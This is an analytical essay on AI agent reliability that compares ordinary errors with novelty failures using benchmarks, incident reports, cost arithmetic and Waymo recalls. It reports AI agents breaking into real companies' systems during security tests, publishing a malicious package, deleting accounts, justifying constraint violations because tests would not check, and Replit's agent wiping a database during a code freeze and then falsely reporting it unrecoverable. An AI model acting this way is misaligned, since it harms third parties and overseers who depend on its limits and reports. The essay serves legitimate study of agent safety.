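Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudging a position, direction or path was involved in 31% of wrong answers, and miscounting objects in 23% (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). The visual share is high partly because 316 of the 544 questions include an image, but those questions also produced about twice as many wrong answers per question as the ones without images.

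Miscounting mugs in a picture isn't necessarily an ordinary error, because a question that is easy for people may be neither familiar to a model nor within its skill. Models have presumably trained on a huge number of pictures of mugs, but counting the ones without steam may still be an unfamiliar task, since few captions record that number.

The model may also lack the skill. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) points out that people learn to see from the bottom up, starting with basic shapes and groupings. Developers train image-reading models directly on complex tasks, so the models often skip those basics. A person counts mugs using abilities practised since infancy, which the model may never have properly acquired even though it can describe the whole scene fluently.

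Models can also succeed at unfamiliar tasks. With its special set-up, GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, where it had to discover the rules of the games for itself. How easy people find a task is therefore a poor guide to how familiar it is to a model, or to how well the model will do.

Kelly and colleagues found that more thinking helped far less on visual questions than on questions about text and symbols, which suggests that the visual mistakes don't come mainly from carelessness. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) reports a more direct test of the cause, on older models and a different set of perception puzzles. Retraining the part of the model that processes images improved results quickly, but worked examples in the prompt and further training of the language part did not improve them.

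These findings suggest that the error often occurs before any reasoning starts. A model that counts the mugs correctly on three attempts out of four may be seeing them badly every time, just as a careful person with poor eyesight may read a distant sign correctly only on some days. This is an exception to the rule of thumb that mixed results point to an ordinary error.

Novelty may explain the failures on the puzzles, since the image-processing part adapted quickly once trained on them. It explains the failures on the exam less well, because mugs and neon signs are everyday sights. Those failures are better described as a persistent limit of capability that makes a model unreliable on familiar objects. The mistakes on text questions, where extra reasoning helped more, are closer to ordinary errors.

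### How often would a user see these errors?

Neither test gives a failure rate for daily use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes testing to find faults from testing to estimate reliability for particular users. A test that mirrors real use may find fewer new faults, but it gives better evidence of how often users will encounter faults.

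Humanity's First Exam is designed to find faults. ShellBench is closer to real use because its scenarios come from common requests, but its developers deliberately put conflicting records in the workspaces, and the review of each task's difficulty used trial runs by GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. All-or-nothing grading lowers the scores further. In the restaurant task, for example, a user who got the right restaurant and four of the five file names would probably not call the result a failure.

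The exam's mix of causes doesn't apply to agents either. Perception was the main cause of wrong answers on the exam, but a minor cause of the failures that Yang, Wu and colleagues found on live websites. ShellBench's agents worked mainly with files, through commands and tool calls, so most of their mistakes probably had little to do with vision. An agent that counts stock from photographs would be much more prone to the perception errors seen on the exam.

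## Serious incidents: rare situations and familiar mistakes

A wrong answer on a benchmark harms nobody, and even the wrong refunds on τ-bench came from a simulated airline. But in 2026, several models broke into real organizations' systems while taking security tests.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four such incidents, covering seven runs by its Claude models. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a practice network and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a route open. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model was allowed to attack, and the models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking.

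Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) describes a similar case in which a testing partner's error gave Meta's model internet access. The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google had confirmed that Gemini entered real companies' systems during tests.

| Claude model | What else was unusual | What the model assumed | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Clues in the exercise led to a public software repository | The internet it could reach was a simulation | Published a malicious package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database |
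| Internal research model | Its target shut down partway through | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into an outside organization's system, but stopped after recognizing a real company |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | The real company was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and, in one run, deleted an account |
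| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It had accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up didn't work | The machines it found belonged to the exercise | Took control of an outside machine and read someone's personal information |

Anthropic changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had arguably been reasonable to believe the prompt. By September, the company had found two faults in the models, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could do harm). Anthropic also wrote that it should have relied less on what the models said they believed.

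### The evidence the models discounted

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed signs that the software repository was real. It reasoned that uploading the package would then be a real attack and therefore wrong, but it soon decided that the repository was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. When security companies' scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took the scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

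Anthropic tested whether the model could interpret such evidence correctly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each output from the run without the preceding history. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly judged the system to be real in about 1% of its actions. It had treated the system as part of the simulation in 72% and ignored the question in the other 27%.

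This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer the question, whereas the model in the run could ignore it. The model had also read a prompt saying there was no internet access, which the copies hadn't, and it was reasonable to consider a statement from the people running the test. But the model had hundreds of opportunities to revise its view and never ran a systematic check.

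Anthropic then repeatedly restarted the run from just before the model committed to its plan and changed what the model saw. When the signs of a real system were stronger, the model noted that the target might be real in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet reliably stopped the original plan, and even then the model looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of restarts.

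Weakening the false belief did not make the model more cautious, which suggests that the belief was not the only problem. The model also seems to have given too little weight to the possibility of harm.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When Anthropic paused its run at various points and asked whether the company was real, it answered yes 89% of the time. But it also said 75% of the time that it was authorized to access the company's system. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model always acknowledged that the authorization did not cover one.

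Evidence that the company was real made little difference to what Opus 4.7 did. It acted against the company's site in 69% of restarts normally and in 67% after seeing a record that the company's web address was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved only reading. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

### Was this novelty or an ordinary error?

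There is a good case that novelty caused the failure. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no intended solution within its limits. The models had also trained largely in simulated environments, where "this isn't real" was usually the correct conclusion. Anthropic suspects that this training biased them towards that conclusion whenever the evidence was unclear. If so, the failure resembles the example of the "hold" command that charges a card, because in both cases a habit that worked in training became harmful when one hidden fact changed. The clock is a smaller example, since a model trained mostly on data from before 2026 may treat the current date as a sign that the setting isn't real.

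But the mistakes were common. Acting on an unchecked assumption was also the largest cause of failure in the terminal study. Mythos 5 could usually recognize a real system when it saw the evidence in isolation, and Opus 4.7 could tell that it lacked permission once someone asked who had given permission.

The models also lost track of instructions quickly. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to leave systems outside the task alone, the model stopped immediately in 90% of restarts. If it had taken three more steps since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. This resembles the neglected specifications in the terminal study, though here the agent's recent actions seem to have influenced it more than the instruction did.

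Milder versions of the same reasoning appeared in training. Anthropic's automated classifiers flagged roughly 2% to 4% of training episodes as cases where a model recognized a constraint and then justified violating it. For Mythos 5, the most common justification was that the tests wouldn't check for the violation.

Calling the incidents ordinary errors also has a weakness, because an agent that knows it may be harming someone and continues anyway has done more than overlook a fact. Anthropic classifies the behaviour as misalignment, which concerns what a model is disposed to do as well as what it gets wrong. That disposition can show up in both familiar and unfamiliar situations.

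### Circumstance and cause

The argument that these incidents were novel is mostly about their circumstances, while the argument that they were ordinary errors is mostly about what the models did. How often such a situation arises is a separate question from which mistake turned it into harm, because a rare situation can expose a mistake that the agent makes all the time.

These incidents required both a rare situation and a familiar mistake. A sealed test network would have kept the models from reaching the outside systems, and even an open one would have been harmless if the models had checked their assumptions and acted on what they found. It makes little sense to call either one the real cause, but they need different fixes.

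Testing different models in the same situation is one way to separate the effects of rare situations from those of familiar mistakes. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. These rates are probably too high, because another AI system adjusted each scenario to provoke bad behaviour, and the models were correct whenever they concluded that the scenario was fake. The large differences between models still suggest that the situation alone doesn't determine the outcome.

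Another way is to look at a case without the misconfiguration. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran a security challenge 122 times with several models, and deliberately gave them internet access, as it normally did at the time. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among Mythos 5's 43 runs. Such incidents can therefore happen without an accidental internet connection.

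How rare the circumstances were also depends on how broadly one describes them. Few agents will take a hacking test with an accidental route to the internet. But the security tests were also an extreme example of a common situation, in which an agent's instructions don't match what it finds. In ShellBench's restaurant task, for example, a saved page listed a closed restaurant as open.

### The Replit deletion

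In July 2025, an agent did serious damage in a much more routine situation. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with the AI agent on Replit, a coding platform. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. The agent still wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

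The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. This was false, and Lemkin recovered it by rolling the database back to an earlier state.

Code freezes and live databases are standard in software work, and the instruction was explicit, so this looks like an ordinary error. The agent later wrote that it had panicked after seeing an empty query result, but that explanation is weak evidence of what happened, for the same reason that Anthropic came to distrust its models' statements about their beliefs.

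The harm was large because the agent had access to the live database. The same command on a test copy would have set the work back a few minutes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change limits the damage from a mistake even if the agent is just as likely to make it.

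### Harmful actions on an ordinary desktop

One deletion can't show whether agents tend to behave this way. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested for the tendency directly. The study, by the University of California, Riverside, with Microsoft and NVIDIA, calls it blind goal-directedness, meaning the pursuit of a goal regardless of whether it is safe, feasible or sensible in context.

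The researchers wrote 90 tasks for a simulated Linux desktop, 30 of each of three types, and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, which deleted all the files. A language model judged whether each agent set out to do something undesirable and whether it finished.

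| Type of task | Set out to do it | Completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that is apparent only from the context | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Ambiguous request | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible request | 87.4% | 28.9% |
| All tasks | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The last type had a low completion rate partly because nearly half of its tasks were impossible. The two smallest models also completed few harmful actions, but mainly because they were bad at operating the computer.

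Most of these situations involved familiar programs and files, and the agents often had the knowledge they needed. In one run, a user asked the agent to protect confidential files with a setting that would open them to everyone. The agent, which ran on OpenAI's o4-mini, noted that the setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, then applied the insecure setting anyway.

When Shayegani and colleagues told agents to consider the context and reflect before each step, the share of tasks on which Claude Opus 4 set out to do something undesirable fell from 63.3% to 21.1%, and GPT-4.1's share fell from 84.4% to 44.4%. The instructions contained no facts about the individual tasks, so the models could already recognize many of the problems. However, users rarely tell agents to look for problems, as these instructions did.

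The researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% is not a failure rate for everyday use. The models are also now more than a year old. The judge agreed with people on 93.75% of the labels compared, but these came from only 48 runs, all by GPT-4.1. Every action took place on a virtual machine and no company was involved, but Cawley (2026), covering the study for the press in May, wrote in *Study* that the errors damaged the company 41% of the time.

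### Why incidents can't be counted

People publish incident reports about failures that were serious or surprising, and rarely about small mistakes such as booking a flight that lands at the wrong time. The reports therefore can't show how common ordinary errors or novelty failures are, and the mix of the two in published reports may differ greatly from the mix among all failures.

The agent in the first section has 90 ordinary errors and 10 novelty failures. If one in 100 of the ordinary errors led to a public report, compared with half of the novelty failures, there would be on average 0.9 reports of ordinary errors and five of novelty failures. Novelty would then account for 85% of the reports but only 10% of the failures. Public reports could also overrepresent ordinary errors, because an agent that ignores a plain instruction makes a better news story than one confused by an obscure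 change in a booking system.

Incident reports also usually omit the number of comparable runs in which the same thing could have gone wrong, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. For example, nobody outside Replit knows how often its agent worked on a live database without damaging it.

Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never gave the model both an open route to the internet and a target it couldn't reach. Measuring the risk requires knowing how often models caused harm under those conditions, and nobody has counted the runs that met them. Anthropic also doesn't know how often such conditions arise in ordinary use. UK AISI's 10 runs out of 122 are more informative, but they come from a single challenge.

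Even the number of known incidents depends on who looks for them. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed in July that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The incidents in that first review affected three organizations. Anthropic had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 dates from January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed those transcripts. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks, but the disclosures may have clustered more because companies were searching than because failures had increased.

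Less serious cases are even easier to miss. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists several with minimal real-world impact, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee. We know about these because the company searched its own records and chose to publish what it found. Most people who use agents have no comparable records to search, so a wrongly submitted form may never be counted as a failure.

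## Which errors must fall before work can be handed over

An organization that did keep full records of its agent's work could split the failure rate into two parts:

failure rate = (share of familiar tasks × error rate on them) + (share of novel tasks × error rate on them)

Suppose an agent fails on 5% of familiar tasks, which make up 98% of its work, and on half of novel tasks, which make up the other 2%. In every 100 tasks, it fails on an average of 4.9 familiar ones (98 × 0.05) and 1.0 novel one (2 × 0.5), so its total failure rate is 5.9%.

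Ordinary errors cause 83% of these failures, so they are the obvious place to start. But if the agent made no ordinary errors, it would still fail on 1% of its tasks because of novelty. Once the error rate on familiar tasks falls below about 1.02%, novelty causes most of the remaining failures.

How far each error rate has to fall depends on the target. The table gives one way of reaching each.

| Success rate | Error rate on familiar tasks | Error rate on novel tasks |
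|---|---|---|
| 94.1% (the agent as it is) | 5% | 50% |
| 95% | 4% | 50% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 25% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% | 2.5% |

The agent can reach 95% by improving only on familiar tasks. To reach 99.9%, it must fail on fewer than 5% of novel tasks even if it never makes an ordinary error.

The formula counts every failure on a familiar task as an ordinary error, although some happen because the task is too hard or a tool is broken. It also attributes every failure on a novel task to novelty. If the agent would have failed on 5% of those tasks anyway, novelty accounts for 0.9 of the 1.0 points.

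Severity affects the comparison more than either of these. Suppose an ordinary error costs $20 and a novelty failure costs 50 times as much, $1,000, as in the first section. In every 100 tasks, ordinary errors would cost $98 and novelty failures $1,000. Cutting the error rate on novel tasks from 50% to 45% would save $100, slightly more than eliminating every ordinary error. In this example, novelty failures cost more in total if each one costs more than 4.9 times as much as an ordinary error. An ordinary error could also be the more costly kind, as in the Replit deletion.

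### Which remedies reach which errors

One cheap remedy is to run the agent three times and take the majority answer. If each run is wrong with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the majority is wrong with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

For a 5% error rate, this gives about 0.7%. In the invented example, voting would cut ordinary errors from 4.9 failures per 100 tasks to 0.7. It would not reduce failures on the novel tasks, because when each attempt has a 50% chance of being wrong, so does the majority of three. Novelty would then cause nearly 60% of the failures. Where an agent is wrong more than half the time, voting makes it wrong more often.

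Voting also can't correct a mistake that all three runs share. If an agent always reads "lands before noon" as "departs before noon", all three runs will vote for the wrong flight. Even a few shared mistakes remove much of the benefit. Suppose the agent fails on 5% of familiar tasks overall, including 1% that it always fails, and its other mistakes are independent. A majority vote then leaves an error rate of about 1.5%, twice what the formula gives.

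Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, and they warn against multiplying agents' failure rates as if the failures were independent. A second agent helps if it brings new evidence or actually checks the work. If it only rereads the first agent's summary, it may lose details without adding anything. In the desktop experiments, about half of GPT-5's estimated failures came from tasks it never solved in ten attempts, and voting among its own runs would not have fixed those.

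Other remedies differ in whether somebody has to foresee the problem. The flight example shows this.

| Remedy | The flight that lands at 12:40 | The "hold" that charges the card |
|---|---|---|
| Software that compares the arrival time with noon | Catches it | Misses it |
| A question to the user | Helps only if the request was unclear | Helps only if the user knows the new system |
| A person who approves each step | Catches it if they read the arrival time | Probably misses it, because a hold looks routine |
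| Refundable tickets only | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |
| Stopping when unsure | Rarely helps, because the agent has no doubts | Rarely helps, for the same reason |

Checks work best on ordinary errors because people know what to check for. A broad limit can also stop a failure that nobody predicted, but only if it is in the right place. If the scaffold requires approval before any "buy" command, a "hold" command that buys a ticket will still get through. A card that declines every charge until the user approves it would block the unwanted ticket, whatever the command was called.

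Pan and colleagues recommend controls of this second type. They want every tool call, request for credentials and outgoing message to pass through a separate control that the agent can't alter or switch off. In their view, a company should specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but give the agent no more authority than untrusted software. Depending on the risk, the control should keep a more detailed log, pause the agent, ask a person or cut off the agent's access.

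Human review can also miss errors, because the reviewer may share the agent's mistaken assumption. Pan and colleagues describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current. The technician accepts it and does the wrong thing, although no single part of the system seems to have failed.

They also argue that an agent behaves reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and hands the task to a person, so a test shouldn't count this as a failure. Getting agents to notice is difficult, because their confidence is a poor guide to which runs have failed. A change outside the agent is a more dependable signal. For example, the scaffold could pause work whenever a tool's version changes. Pan and colleagues also recommend retesting the affected parts of a system after any change to its model, prompts, tools or workflow. These checks would catch the new booking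 system if the airline announced it, but they would miss an unannounced change to the rule behind "hold".

### Why tests miss rare cases

Novel tasks can be so rare that a test includes none. If 0.1% of an agent's work is novel, a random sample of 100 tasks will contain no novel tasks about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). The agent could get a perfect score on such a sample and still fail every novel task it is given later.

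Larger samples help, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as the target failure rate falls. If an agent's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it completes *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 0.1%, this chance drops below 5% at 2,995 runs. A tester therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is under 0.1%. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4,700 runs in total. Showing a rate under 0.01% takes ten times as many runs.

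Even 3,000 runs without a failure are weak evidence that an agent can handle novel tasks. If 0.1% of tasks are novel, the sample will contain about three of them. An agent that makes no ordinary errors but fails on half its novel tasks would have a 22% chance of passing all 3,000. The tester would then be right that its overall failure rate is under 0.1%, but wouldn't know how often it fails on novel tasks.

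The runs must also be independent and representative of the real work. Running 100 tasks 30 times each gives 3,000 results but only 100 situations. Most agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and τ-bench, are far too small for this purpose.

Random tests seldom reach the conditions that carry most of the risk, so Pan and colleagues recommend creating those conditions on purpose, which engineers call accelerated testing. A tester can increase the number of tasks, feed the agent corrupted or misleading inputs, or make its tools fail. Pan and colleagues suggest planting traps in web pages, damaging the agent's memory, and offering it tools it isn't authorized to use.

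Accelerated tests find weaknesses sooner, but a tester who fills half the sample with cases designed to cause failure can't calculate the everyday failure rate from the result without records of how often each condition occurs in real use. The tests also cover only the conditions the tester thought of, so they work better for rare situations that people can foresee than for truly new ones.

### How reliable does an agent need to be?

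*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should have to be. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but it would be unacceptable if its output took effect without review.

Assisted coding is among the uses that demand the least reliability, because a developer reads each change before accepting it. The paper gives this as the reason coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes. Ordinary errors matter most here because each one takes up some of the developer's time. Review may become less effective as the agent improves. At a failure rate of 5.9%, about one change in 17 has a fault. At 0.1%, only one in 1,000 does, and a developer who hasn't seen a fault for weeks may stop reading closely.

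A company can use its costs to estimate which errors must fall before an agent does office work unattended. Suppose the invented agent saves $5 of staff time per task, or $500 per 100 tasks. Its failures cost $1,098 over those 100 tasks, so the company loses money. Eliminating every ordinary error would reduce that cost to $1,000, which is still more than the agent saves. If the company could undo most of the damage, so that a novelty failure cost $100 instead of $1,000, the total would fall to $198 and the agent would pay for itself even if it made just as many mistakes. Such damage can be undone when the agent buys a refundable ticket or deletes a file that has a backup, but not when it emails confidential information to the wrong person.

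*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also suggests that companies set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a pilot into regular service. A time horizon can't be used as such a minimum, because METR publishes it for success rates of 50% and 80%.

Safety-critical systems have much stricter targets. The paper cites a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limit of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. This limit isn't directly comparable with an agent's failure rate, because it counts hours instead of tasks and covers only catastrophic errors. Test flights alone can't practically confirm that a system meets it. By the same arithmetic as before, that would take about three billion hours without a catastrophe, or some 340,000 years of continuous flight.

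Aviation and nuclear regulators therefore also look at how a system works. According to the paper, the FAA requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Language-model agents fit such rules badly. In the desktop experiments, their results still varied after the researchers removed randomness from the model itself.

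### What still went wrong with driverless cars

Driverless cars are a useful precedent because Waymo has already made ordinary crashes rare. Its robotaxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

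Waymo did this analysis itself, but it used crash reports that US regulators require and publish, so outsiders can repeat it. The human benchmark covers only ordinary streets, not freeways, where many of Waymo's recent problems occurred.

Waymo must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Waymo's filings since December 2025 describe several failures that remained.

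The first involved school buses, which US drivers must stop for while the red lights are flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. The software also had a rule against blocking buses and other priority vehicles. After an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour, it sometimes treated the car as blocking the bus and needing to move. Police issued 12 citations, and nobody was hurt.

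Waymo updated every car by mid-November 2025, but the problem continued. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining school-bus incidents in Austin, including two from January 2026. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA began looking into whether the update had worked in November 2026, because most of the known violations came after it.

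The next recall concerned floods. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

Freeway construction proved harder to fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 cases from April and May 2026 in which Waymo cars entered construction zones. In Phoenix, six cars drove past signs for a closed ramp. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Waymo found that the software had failed to recognize the zone, had given too much priority to avoiding another hazard, or both. Waymo finished updating the cars on 29 June.

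Waymo had 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or an injury. California banned Waymo from its freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. Before it can return to California's freeways, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

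The drop from 13 incidents to 11 can't show whether the June update helped without the number of freeway miles driven in each period. Pan and colleagues illustrate the problem with older data on 479 occasions when test cars from four companies dropped out of self-driving mode. The companies rank in a different order by number of events than by events per mile.

### Were these novelty failures?

The school-bus failure looks more like an ordinary error. Stopping for a school bus is a basic part of driving in the United States, and Waymo's cars had not shown this fault before the August update. The update caused a conflict between two familiar rules.

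The flood case is closer to a novelty failure, since robotaxis rarely meet deep water on fast roads. But the car had detected the danger and drove on anyway, much as Mythos 5 noticed signs that a system was real and continued. The construction zone cases are the most ambiguous. Waymo calls the circumstances in its latest recall unusual, but construction is common on freeways, and the company had tested its cars on California's freeways for years before offering public rides there.

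So the most visible remaining failures came mainly from less common situations, but the cars often had the information they needed. Recalls, like published agent incidents, are a selective record. They cover failures that the company or a regulator considered serious, most of which caused no crash.

Waymo's crash data, by contrast, show about 180 crashes that injured someone, of which 88 were front-to-rear collisions, perhaps the most ordinary kind of crash. The count includes crashes that other drivers caused, so it doesn't show how often Waymo's software made a mistake. NHTSA is investigating another case, in which a Waymo car struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school. The child had minor injuries. A child running into the road is a familiar danger, and a collision like this may happen even when the driver makes no error.

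Agents differ from Waymo's cars in ways that limit the comparison. Waymo's cars do one job in 15 cities, while an office agent may use dozens of programs that change without notice, so a much larger share of its work could be novel. Waymo also owns its whole fleet, which let it update every car within weeks and withdraw them all from freeways. An agent's model, scaffold and tools often come from different companies, none of which can fix or withdraw the whole system alone.

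Other differences favour agents. Some office work needs much less reliability than driving because its mistakes, unlike a crash, can be undone, for example by restoring a spreadsheet from a backup. Office work is also easier to repeat, since an agent can attempt the same bookkeeping task a thousand times on a test copy, while a car on a public road meets each situation once.

Crash rates don't measure how often a task succeeds. A car can miss a turn or block a lane without hitting anyone, and Waymo's crash figures would not record it. An agent that fails to save a form has failed its task even if nobody is harmed. Waymo's record therefore shows that harmful errors became rare in ordinary traffic, but not that its cars rarely make mistakes.

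### Consistency or novelty as the binding limit

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and their Princeton colleagues, argues that agents need to plan and carry out their work more consistently, not just choose better actions, because their reliability has improved much more slowly than their ability. It names consistency and predictability as the areas that most need research.

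Their argument fits the invented agent at its current error rates. A company testing it would see about five ordinary failures for every novelty failure. The ordinary failures would probably lead the company to keep a person in charge long before it had learned much about the rare cases.

The best reply draws on the same paper. The format changes that most models handled well were mild, and the researchers note that companies also move databases and update tools while agents are in use. If the rare failures caused by such changes do most of the harm, an agent could become very consistent and still be unfit to work alone.

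Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has doubts about GPT-6 Astra's robustness, comes closest to the view that novelty is what limits agents' reliability. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), he argued that neural networks transfer poorly to conditions unlike their training and work best in a stable world. If that is still true, more practice on familiar tasks will raise an agent to the 99% ceiling in the invented example but no higher.

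One point from Pan and colleagues supports the view that novelty is the limit, though they don't argue for that view themselves. Most agent failures do little harm and a few are catastrophic, so the average failure is a poor guide to the risk. California's regulator acted on similar reasoning when it banned Waymo from freeways over a few incidents that injured no one, despite the company's low crash rate on ordinary streets.

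However, the break-ins during security tests showed that a familiar mistake can cause damage even in a rare situation. If agents learned to check their assumptions everywhere, both error rates in the formula would fall and the 99% ceiling would rise.

The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether good habits carry over to new situations. The experiment by Shayegani and colleagues offers some evidence that they do, since a general instruction to reflect helped on tasks it did not describe. But in the training experiments by Lv and colleagues, practice with one kind of tool failure did little to prepare their small model for another.
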